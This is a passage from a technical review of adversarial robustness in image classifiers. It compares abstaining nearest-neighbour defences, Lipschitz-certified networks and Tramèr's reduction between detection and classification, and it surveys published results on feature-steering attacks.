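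How much the bound excludes depends mostly on K. If g = 1.2 and u = 0.2, the gap is 1, which is generous for vectors that can be at most 2 apart. With K = 10, an attack that escapes refusal must then change the image by at least 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about half a grey level on each of the 3,072 pixel values, so the bound excludes some very small attacks. With K = 1,000, the limit is 0.001. Changing a single pixel value by one grey level moves the image by 0.004, so the bound excludes no change that an image file can store. K would have to be below 0.57 for the bound to exclude the common attack of 8/255 on every pixel value, which has a Euclidean size of 1.74.

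More confidence makes the bound weaker, because a smaller α raises u and lowers g. Atienza and colleagues ask whether the gap stays positive at useful confidence levels, and report in their supplementary results that it does. The main text gives no value for K. K would also have to account for scaling the features to length 1, which magnifies the distances between short vectors.

The experiments therefore test SPADE as a detector and do not measure the theorem's bound. They use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and ImageNet, with ResNet, VGG and vision transformer networks. The attack tests cover only the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet. The table averages results over four attack sizes, from 0.001 to 0.004. "Ranking" is the chance that the detector rates an attacked image as stranger than a clean one; guessing would score 50%. "Clean refusals" is the share of clean images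 that the detector refuses at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ranking | CIFAR-10, clean refusals | CIFAR-100, ranking | CIFAR-100, clean refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 86.1% | 54.4% | 84.5% | 52.7% |
| Plain nearest-neighbour distance | 85.8% | 54.2% | 83.7% | 56.0% |
| Network's own confidence | 82.0% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 50.5% |

Catching 95% of these attacks requires refusing about half of all clean images. The tail fit improves little on the plain distance, at least with all the training data. It helps more clearly in detecting unfamiliar natural images when only a small part of the training set is available. SPADE's performance then stays stable, while that of the plain distance drops.

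Atienza and colleagues also used an easy attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes a single gradient and changes every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the network's error. The calculation does not include the detector. They applied the attack to training images, which networks often place in tighter clusters than new images. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how SPADE would fare against an attacker who tries to land near a training point of the wrong class.

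### Nearest neighbours that always answer

Before SPADE, several papers studied when nearest-neighbour rules without abstention withstand small changes to the input. These papers measure distances directly between inputs, which amounts to taking F as the identity map, with K = 1.

The loss of robustness that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove for a fixed number of neighbours k in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* occurs only where labels are noisy. Suppose one label in ten is wrong around a test point. With k = 1, a large enough training set contains a wrongly labelled point arbitrarily close to the test point, and the attacker can move the test point next to it. With k = 5, the probability that most of the five neighbours are wrongly labelled is about 0.9%, so a large enough training set also contains such groups nearby. Where the labels are certain and the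 classes are separated, one neighbour is enough for robustness.

A k that grows fast enough to prevent this is too large to be practical, so Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose cleaning the training data instead. They keep every point whose label agrees with a confident vote of its neighbours, if all points close to it pass the same test. They then delete the fewest other points needed to ensure that no two points of different classes are close, and run the ordinary rule with k = 1.

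Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, simplify this to a method they call adversarial pruning. It deletes the fewest training points needed to leave points of different classes at least 2ε apart, then trains any local classifier on the rest. If a test point is at distance d < ε from a remaining training point of its own class, no change smaller than ε − d can alter its nearest-neighbour label. With dense data, this bound approaches ε.

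Finding the smallest set of points to delete is a standard graph problem. A line joins every two points of different classes that are too close, and the goal is to remove as few points as possible so that no line remains. A fast algorithm solves this exactly for two classes. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

The outlier removal of Balcan and colleagues is cruder than adversarial pruning. It can delete a whole tight cluster because of a single mislabelled point, while adversarial pruning deletes only that point. A defender with noisy labels could therefore avoid many refusals on clean inputs by using adversarial pruning before setting τ.

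The two ways of cleaning aim at different classifiers. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's method approaches the robustness of the most accurate classifier, which may itself be fragile. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give an example on a line where the more probable label alternates in strips narrower than the attacker's reach. The most accurate classifier follows the strips, so an attacker can change its answer at every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, even under attack. Yang and colleagues therefore aim at the classifier that is correct and stable within ε on the largest share of inputs, and interpret pruning as a way to approximate it from a finite sample.

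Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that if the classes are more than 2ε apart, nearest neighbours converge to this best classifier as the data grow, both for k = 1 and for any k that grows more slowly than the training set. If the classes are closer together, nearest neighbours still converge to it when the data are pruned first. Histogram classifiers, which cut the space into cells and take a vote in each, can fail even when the classes are well apart. In their example, positive points fill the line from 0 to 0.25 and negative points fill it from 0.5 to 1. The cell between them is empty, and the histogram labels it negative by default. An attacker who can move a point by 0.1 can therefore get every positive point above 0.15 misclassified, which is 20% of all the data if the classes are equally common. A classifier that answered "don't know" in empty cells would not make this mistake.

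In feature space, these results need the classes to be 2Kε apart instead of 2ε. They don't remove the need for a small K.

### Networks with a certified Lipschitz bound

One can also build the small K into the network and use it to decide when to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a refusal class to an ordinary classifier. For each class i they compute a bound Kᵢ on how fast that class's score can change with the input. If class j has the highest score, the refusal class receives the score

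max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ],

where yᵢ is the score of class i. This is how close the strongest rival could come if the attack raised its score and lowered that of class j as much as the bounds allow. If the refusal score is the highest, the network abstains.

Suppose "cat" scores 5.0 and "dog" 3.2, and the attacker's limit is ε = 36/255, or 0.141, a standard value in this literature. If both bounds are 5, the refusal score is 3.2 + (5 + 5) × 0.141 = 4.61, and the network answers "cat". If both are 10, the refusal score is 6.02, which is above 5.0, so the network abstains. Whenever the network answers, no change of up to ε can make another class's score overtake the winner's. An attacker may still be able to force a refusal.

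The refusals lie near the boundaries between classes, where the distance threshold τ has no special effect. Leino and colleagues train the network on the usual loss and treat refusal as an answer that is never correct, so training favours low bounds and wide margins. On CIFAR-10 the resulting bound was 15.8, while an ordinarily trained network of the same design had a bound on the order of ten million.

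Such bounds are global, so one steep region far from the data could weaken the certificate everywhere. But Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points that local bounds can certify, some other function certifies the same points with a global bound. Their proof constructs this function from nearest neighbours, making its value grow in proportion to the distance from the nearest-neighbour decision boundary. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

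Newer networks fix the constant in advance. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, so that the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule: if all the scores together have Lipschitz constant L, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

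A large lead doesn't give a certified radius unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies in this group. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a proof that no change within the radius alters the label. The method keeps the matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which allows networks of up to two billion parameters. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and includes BRONet, a 2025 network with the same kind of guarantee.

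| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
| BRONet, 2025, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

"Generated images" are extra training images made by an image generator. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

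These radii are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 36/255 is about two thirds of a grey level per pixel value, and an attack of 8/255 on every value is twelve times as large. Larger radii require refusing more clean images, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. An attacker must use part of the permitted change to reach a class boundary, and only the rest can build a lead for the wrong class. The defender can therefore catch every successful attack within radius ε by refusing all inputs with a lead below √2 · L · ε. On a CIFAR-10 network with Lipschitz constant L = 1, this rule refused 10.5% of clean images for ε = 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3, 58.5% for 0.5 and 95.0% for 1.0.

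For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate made separately at each input. At ε = 0.5, one version of their detector refused 93.6% of clean images on a standard CIFAR-10 network and 32.2% on one trained on attacked images. That drop supports making features more robust, even when the defender can also abstain. But the estimate is proven valid only for some attacks, and checking whether a given attack is one of them requires the original image, which a defender doesn't have.

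A certificate is also reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. A common way of calculating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look smoother than it is. According to Brau and colleagues, formal verification of Leino and colleagues' method uncovered exploitable errors in its reference program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius where attacks succeeded. Overestimating the constant is safe, but *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) notes that a loose bound makes such a network reject more inputs than necessary.

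### What smoothness costs, and where it is missing

The usual objection is that smoothness lowers clean accuracy. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 85.7% of clean images correctly and the certified one 77.0%. The objection is now much weaker for small radii on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to that of ordinary training. LipNeXt needed 512 million parameters and generated training images to reach that figure, and larger radii still reduce clean accuracy substantially. AOL, an older design in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, certifies 49.0% of images at a radius of 108/255 without generated training images, more than LipNeXt does under the same conditions, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy falls by 16 points when the target radius rises from 36/255 to 1.

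More training data improves certified accuracy slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Also, not every kind of network is available in a smooth version. Standard attention layers, the core of the transformers used in today's language models and many image models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

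Balcan and colleagues do not dispute that smooth features would be better, but their defence is for trained networks that lack them. In the example with r = 1 and τ = 0.3, an attacker limited to ε = 36/255 cannot obtain a wrong label if K is below about 5. With K = 1,000, the features can move by 141, and the smoothness argument gives no protection. But if the features move along one random line in 512 dimensions, the bound on robust error with 50,000 training points is still below 10⁻²⁶⁰.

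In some applications, smoothness would not help even if it had no drawbacks. A company that improves its rating with new job titles makes a large change to the input, which a certificate for small changes doesn't cover, however low K is. A distance threshold may still detect the manipulation if the company cannot move its features close to those of a better employer.

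## The view that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

A distance threshold is one way of detecting attacks. Tramèr (2022, first released in July 2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that for attacks of limited size, detecting an attack is almost as hard as labelling the attacked input correctly. Researchers had often assumed that detection was much easier. A detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be too slow to run. Abstention would then increase the size of change a defender can withstand by little more than a factor of two, which is hard to reconcile with Balcan and colleagues' proof that abstention can determine whether the defender wins or loses.

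### The reduction and its proof

Here, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust at an input x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every changed version of x within distance ε, either answers y or refuses. Refusing therefore counts as an error only when the input is unchanged.

Tramèr's classifier treats an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of x, as follows:

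1. Run the detector on x̂. If it answers, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for any input x′ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search cannot fail, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead, but by the triangle inequality

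d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector gives no wrong label within ε of x, so x′ has the label y. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust. On clean inputs, it gives the same answer as the detector whenever the detector answers, so its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid words are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid word.

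Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector refuses an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε, to x̂, and obtains a wrong label without being refused. Then every input within ε/2 of x̂ must have that wrong label. This includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x. Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof needs midpoints to exist, as they do for pixel values on a continuous scale. The construction lowers clean accuracy, because the detector refuses clean inputs near a decision boundary.

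### What "nearly" hides

The factor of two depends on refusals carrying no penalty, and Chen and colleagues object to this assumption. Suppose a detector must label changes of up to αε correctly and may refuse only larger ones. Their theorem for two classes shows how to build such a detector from a classifier that is robust at (1 + α)ε/2, given the best choice of refusal margin. This radius is Tramèr's ε/2 at α = 0 and 0.6ε at α = 0.2. At α = 1 it is ε, so abstention has no advantage. In the other direction, Tramèr's search turns such a detector into a classifier robust at the same (1 + α)ε/2 if the search radius is shortened to (1 − α)ε/2.

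*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) uses a related construction that also limits forced refusals. If the detector checks all points within ε of x̂ for other labels, any answer it gives is the original classifier's answer on the clean input. The detector never refuses if the original classifier's label is constant within 2ε of the clean input.

The difference in computing time can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four grey levels in each of 3,072 pixel values, which gives nine options per value and about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient method could search faster, but it might miss the accepted images if the detector is a neural network.

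The construction uses the finished detector and needs no more training data. Limits on what any classifier can learn from a given amount of data therefore carry over to detectors. If no accurate classifier is robust at ε, no accurate detector is robust at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results showing only that robust classifiers take too long to find do not carry over.

Tramèr argues from experience and leaves open how surprising a slow but robust classifier would be. People recognise slightly altered images, so it is no surprise that robust classifiers exist, but Tramèr knows of no way to turn extra computing into robustness without more data. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, which suggests that data is scarcer than computing.

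### The audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For each, he compared the accuracy claimed at ε, counting refusals of attacked images as successes, with the accuracy at ε/2 of the best robust classifier then known. Where a paper reported separate error rates, he added them up. One CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of attacks, refused at most 20% of clean images and mislabelled 5%, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% for changes of Euclidean size 4, while the best classifier reached 10% at size 2.

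The table shows six of the comparisons. Limits written as fractions of 255 apply to each pixel value, and the others are Euclidean distances.

| Data | Limit ε | Detector's claim at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

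In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of the 12 but not the last row. The MNIST claim is particularly implausible, because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. The audit identifies claims that would amount to a breakthrough in classification. It does not itself break any detector, and a detector that passes may still be weak.

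Results for certified defences closely match the reduction. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier at 8/255 and 32% for the detector at 16/255.

### How later work uses and extends the reduction

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) use Tramèr's figure of 79% as a ceiling for their defence, which trains on the unlabelled test images and refuses to classify those near a boundary. It reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the same experiments, ordinary training on attacked images gave 44.8% without refusals and 63.4% with them, although the attacks were not identical. A factor of two in distance can thus make a difference of many percentage points at a fixed attack size.

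In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that two kinds of defence are equivalent. In the first, the defender must flag the inputs that a published model gets wrong. In the second, the defender must either give a correct answer or flag the input. The equivalence preserves computing time and holds with no limit on the attacker's changes. Because each input has only one correct label, the second defence can be turned into the first by flagging every input on which its answer differs from the model's. Unlike Tramèr's result, this one does not produce a classifier that always answers, since both defenders may flag inputs.

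### Why abstention can still decide the outcome

Tramèr's paper and the paper by Balcan and colleagues do not cite each other, and the comparison below is inferred from their definitions, not a result from either paper. Half of an unlimited distance is still unlimited, so the reduction seems to turn the nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold into a classifier that always answers and still defeats the random-subspace adversary. But Balcan and colleagues proved that no such classifier exists.

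The reduction can be stated without distances, using the general sets of changes that Palumbo and colleagues consider. Suppose an attacker can make certain moves, each of which is reversible. The classifier searches every point one move away from x̂. These points include x, and all are at most two moves from x. A detector that withstands two moves therefore yields a classifier that withstands one. For changes of limited size, two moves double the distance, which gives the factor of two. Tramèr leaves open the case of adversarial patches, where the attacker changes one block of pixels, because patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. In terms of moves, a detector that withstands any two patches yields a classifier that withstands any single patch.

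If a move is any shift within a known subspace S of feature space, two moves combine into a single move, so even the factor of two disappears. The search is also easy, because the classifier only has to project the input and all training points onto the dimensions perpendicular to S and return the label of the nearest projected training point. The projection removes everything the attacker can change. When S has few dimensions compared with feature space, most of the distance between two points usually remains, so well-separated classes stay apart. But neither a classifier nor a detector can tell classes apart under attack if they differ only within S.

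In the employer-rating example, suppose the designer knows that new job titles raise one published ratio by two points for every point they add to another. New titles then don't change the first ratio minus twice the second, so a classifier can use that combination without ever abstaining.

In the random-subspace model, the reduction would work if the classifier could search just the subspace S, but S is drawn at random for each input and the classifier does not know it. Any point of feature space could have reached x̂ along some line, so the classifier would have to search the whole space, where it would find accepted points of every class. The detector does not withstand that larger set of moves either, since some lines lead straight to a training point of the wrong class. It guarantees only that few of the possible subspaces pass close to such a point.

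Learning from earlier attacks doesn't solve this problem. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) examines whether a learner that can query an attacker during training can become robust without knowing which changes are permitted. Such queries can reveal a fixed set of changes, but here they would reveal only subspaces that the next attack won't use.

More computing power would not help, because the attacked features contain too little information about the original. Suppose two equally common classes form tight clusters a distance r apart in 512 dimensions. Each attack moves a point in a random direction, and the adversary chooses the distance so that the attacked points spread evenly over a ball of radius 1,000r around the original. The balls around the two clusters share 99.1% of their volume, and a point in the shared part is equally likely to have come from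 either class. No classifier that uses only the features can label more than about 50.5% of these points correctly. An abstaining classifier can abstain on almost all of them, because it only has to detect that they are far from the data.

Error-correcting codes show the same difference. When an opponent chooses which bits to flip, a code can detect about twice as many errors as it can correct. When the errors are random, a 32-bit checksum misses only about one corruption in four billion, however many bits have changed, but it cannot restore a message whose bits have all become random.

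### What the two results imply for attacks on pixels

For pixel attacks of limited size, the defender knows the set of permitted changes, so Tramèr's reduction applies in full to a network that ends in a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold. One of Balcan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 used simulated random lines in feature space, so its results don't establish robustness to pixel attacks. The robust error was 4.8% and the clean abstention rate 3.3%. If these figures held for pixel attacks of 8/255, they would imply a classifier with at least 91.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% in Tramèr's audit.

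Balcan and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only classifiers that use the feature vector alone. A classifier that also receives the pixels can use the fact that the original image is close by, and can compute where F sends the neighbouring images. In their map built around whole-number points, for example, it can round the attacked input (2.85, 4.80) to (3, 5) and give the correct label. Under their model, abstention is therefore necessary for the last stage of a network, but not necessarily for the whole system.

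For a real network, undoing the attack may require Tramèr's enormous search, while checking a distance threshold takes only one pass through the network and a comparison with the stored training points. Abstention could therefore be useful against pixel attacks even if an equally robust classifier exists in principle, as long as the attacker cannot move the features close to a training point of the wrong class.

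## Do real attackers choose where the features go?

A distance threshold fails once an attacker can place an image's features next to a training point of the wrong class. The guarantees of Balcan and colleagues therefore hold only if the attacker cannot control the directions in which the features move, at least in relation to the training data.

An attacker can beat a high threshold τ even with poor aim. Suppose a wrong-class training point lies at distance D from the original features F(x). Moving the features in a straight line can bring them within τ of that point if at least 1 − (τ/D)² of the movement's squared length points towards it. This share is 19% at τ = 0.9D and 75% at τ = 0.5D. A random direction in 512 dimensions has an average share of 0.2%, so even at τ = 0.9D the aim must be about a hundred times better than chance.

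### Steering one image's features to another's

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues give the best-known evidence that attackers can choose where an image's features go. They paired a source image with an unrelated guide image, then altered the source to bring its features as close as possible to the guide's without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed limit, usually 10 grey levels. The search ignored class labels, but on Caffenet, an early ImageNet network with 4,096 features in the layer they attacked, 95 of 100 altered images received the guide's label and none kept the source's. On other networks the figure was 97 to 100.

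The table gives the distance from the altered image to the guide, as a fraction of the original distance between the source and the guide. It includes an untrained version of the network with random orthogonal weights.

| Limit per pixel value, in grey levels | Trained network | Random orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

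Moving along a uniformly random line in 4,096 dimensions has a probability below 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰ of cutting the distance to a given point to 0.12 of its starting value. To get that close on a typical input, the random-subspace adversary would have to control about 4,037 of the 4,096 dimensions. The results for networks with random weights suggest that the attacker's control comes from the network's design, so better training data might not remove it.

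A threshold would not have stopped these images, because their features were much closer to the guide's than images of the guide's class usually are to their nearest neighbours. On Caffenet, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, and on GoogLeNet 87% did. If a classifier labels the guide instead of abstaining, it will almost always give the altered image the guide's label too.

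Sabour and colleagues also report failures. On small images and handwritten characters, the search worked in some cases, but in others they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. The search also often failed on the same layer of a Caffenet further trained to recognise photographic styles. The small images included CIFAR-10, on which Balcan and colleagues tested their defence, so the results on large photographs may not carry over to those tests.

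Face recognition systems are closer to the nearest-neighbour rule, because they often compare feature vectors directly. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) applied feature steering to a system that assigned each photograph to the nearest of 500 people. With changes limited to 5 grey levels, 95.6% of the attacks produced the identity the attacker chose.

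They also tested a system that accepts two photographs as showing the same person if the similarity of their features exceeds a threshold of 0.448. At that threshold, wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common. The attack raised the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepted from 4.0% to 92.8%. A stricter threshold would presumably have stopped some of them, but also rejected more genuine pairs.

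The attack left traces elsewhere in the network. Massoli and colleagues trained a detector on the distances between an image's features and each person's typical features at 16 successive stages. The only attacks in its training data were ordinary ones on a classifier, but it ranked a steered image as more suspicious than a natural one about 98% of the time when the attacker had chosen a particular identity. When any wrong identity would do, the best figure was 70%. These figures are probably too high because the attackers did not try to evade the detector, but a threshold on the last layer alone still seems to discard useful evidence.

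### Attacks that seek only a wrong label

Most published attacks are designed only to change the label, wherever the features end up. The threshold is more likely to work against these. Sabour and colleagues found that images altered in this way did not lie close to their nearest neighbours in feature space, whereas images from their own attack did. In the face-verification test, a strong label-changing attack with no chosen identity raised the share of wrongly accepted pairs only from 8.0% to 9.3%, while feature steering raised it from 19.9% to 81.5%.

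In a larger measurement, attacks moved images' features part of the way towards the target class. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, altered each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images towards ten unlikely classes, producing 500,000 attacked images. On the network VGG-16, an attacked image was on average 1.26 times as far from images of its own class as those images are from each other. Its distance to images of the target class was 0.73 times the usual distance between the two classes.

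Since the two ratios have different denominators, they don't establish that an attacked image is nearer to its target class than to its own. For VGG-16, that would follow if images of different classes were, on average, less than 1.73 times as far apart as images of the same class. Dong and colleagues don't report that ratio, but they found that the attacked features were unusual for the class the network assigned. A simple statistical model of each class ranked attacked images as more unusual than real ones 82% of the time on AlexNet, 85% on VGG-16 and 93% on ResNet-18.

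They then trained the networks to give attacked and original images similar features. On VGG-16, the distance to the target class rose from 0.73 to 0.92 of the usual gap, while accuracy on clean images fell from 68.2% to 62.8%. But this test reused the attacked images made against the original networks. An attacker who could see the retrained network would probably do better.

*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2019) gives direct evidence about nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour rule on the last convolutional features of a handwritten-digit network labelled 96.75% of clean images correctly. A one-step attack on the network reduced this to 23.29%, and a many-step attack to 4.82%. So the nearest training point usually belonged to a wrong class, although the attack had not aimed at one. The pixel changes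 were large, up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Asadi and colleagues do not report how near that training point was, so a distance threshold might have refused many of these images.

Neural collapse gives even a label-only attack a natural target in feature space. In a collapsed network, each class's features gather at a single point, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards it. The score of a wrong class therefore rises fastest, relative to the right one, when the features move straight from the right class's point towards the wrong class's. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) describes attacked features as "leaping" from one class mean to another in ordinarily trained networks, where they form looser groups than clean features do. Collapse helps the defender by separating the classes, but it also puts a dense group of training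 points at the end of the most natural direction of attack, which helps the attacker. Whether a threshold can tell attacked features from clean ones will depend on how much looser their groups are.

### Attackers who cannot see the network

All these attackers had full access to the network, which makes these white-box attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one where the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. Such an attacker can build altered images on a different network and hope that they also work on the target.

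Attackers seem to lose much of their control over where the features go when their images are transferred to another network. Sabour and colleagues tested their steered images on networks other than the one used to make them. On average, 54% of the images were mislabelled, but usually not with the guide image's label. This is the best evidence for something like random directions, because the features still move far enough to cause errors but the attacker no longer chooses where they end up. Sabour and colleagues didn't apply a distance threshold in this test, so we can't tell how many of the mislabelled images a defender would have caught.

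An attacker can regain some control by attacking several networks at once. Dong and colleagues jointly attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and each altered image moved towards the same target class in all three feature spaces. They chose this method because such images are more likely to fool other networks. Wiyatno and colleagues also review attacks that use a system's answers to train a substitute for it. Many systems take their feature map from a publicly available network, and hiding their final stage conceals very little.

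### Attackers with only a few controls

Some attackers know the network but can make only certain changes. Someone who can only brighten a photograph has one control, and someone who can only rotate it and shift it horizontally or vertically has three. The network determines the path or surface the features can follow, and the attacker picks a point on it. Balcan and colleagues also cite attacks that alter only style, such as the vividness of colours or the sharpness of outlines.

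The path will usually bend, so the bound for a straight line doesn't strictly apply. But with 50,000 training points, 512 dimensions and τ/r = 0.9, the bound for one random line is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a bending path pointed in a thousand unrelated random directions along its length, the total would still be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

It is harder to say whether these paths are random in relation to the data. Photographs of every class vary in brightness, so the features of natural images already vary along some of the directions in which a change in brightness moves them. Darkening a photograph of a dog might move its features towards those of dark photographs of cats. Contrastive training counters this for changes that the designer anticipates. The networks of Balcan and colleagues, for example, learned to keep an image's features similar under random cropping, flipping and colour distortion. The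 defence against such changes relies more on smooth features than on abstention.

### Companies that manipulate a rating

In the employer-rating example, some unknown linear function converts new job titles into movements in feature space. The model assumes that the adversary knows the complete rule and is limited only by having few attributes to change, so the defence does not depend on the company being unaware of how its attributes affect the score.

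This is a strength, because secrecy tends not to last. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) points out that people can learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. In the random-subspace model, the designer is the one who lacks information.

Kleinberg and Raghavan study a designer who knows how effort converts into features. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several actions, and a table of weights determines how much each action adds to each observable feature. In one example, a student can study, cheat on a test or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study raises both the test score and the homework score by 2 points, while an hour of either shortcut raises one score by 3. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it most. If the grade is the sum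 of both scores, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of either shortcut adds 3, so the teacher has made study the best choice without detecting any cheating.

This fails if the shortcuts raise scores too quickly. If each raises its score by 5 points an hour, spending half an hour on each adds 2.5 points to both scores, which is more than an hour of study adds. No grading rule that rewards higher scores can then make study the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the only obstacle is the possibility of replacing the intended effort with other effort in this way. If no such replacement exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the intended effort, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights.

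A designer with this knowledge doesn't need to abstain and can encourage real improvement. The distance threshold can't encourage it, because a company that treats its staff far better than any in the training data will get "don't know", just like one that falsely reports a thousand extra managers. Balcan and colleagues say that they leave self-improvement out of their model.

Ratings also tend to have few features, which weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose a rating uses ten features and 1,000 companies as training points. To keep the bound on robust error at 1%, the threshold can be at most about 32% of r against companies with one random direction, and about 17% against companies with three. With 512 features and 50,000 training points, the limit for one direction was 97%.

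The randomness also differs. If the same linear function applies to every company, they all share one random subspace instead of each getting its own. The average risk is unchanged, but with bad luck, a whole industry may be able to reach a good rating by the same trick.

### Random directions among the pixels

An attacker with less than full control but more than a few controls might have to keep changes to the image within a random subspace of pixel space, but be able to search that subspace freely. Confining the attacker to s random dimensions out of d multiplies the smallest successful change by about √(d/s), according to Fawzi and colleagues' formula. Suppose the smallest change that fools a network averages 0.2 grey levels per pixel value, and people would not notice an average of 8. The change can then be 40 times larger without people noticing, so s needs to be only d/1,600. For an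 image with 150,528 values, that is about 94 random directions.

In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues limited the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written into the image at random positions and sizes. These patterns spanned about 1/228 of the dimensions. A combination too faint to notice made a network classify the picture as a pineapple.

These experiments tested only whether the label changed, so they don't show whether the features came near any training point. The defence of Balcan and colleagues would have its best chance in this setting, because small changes along 94 pixel directions can move the features in at most 94 dimensions. If those dimensions were uniformly random among the 512, a threshold of 0.8r would keep the bound below 1%. But random pixel directions do not become uniformly random feature directions, because the network stretches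 some directions much more than others.

### How much unevenness the guarantee allows

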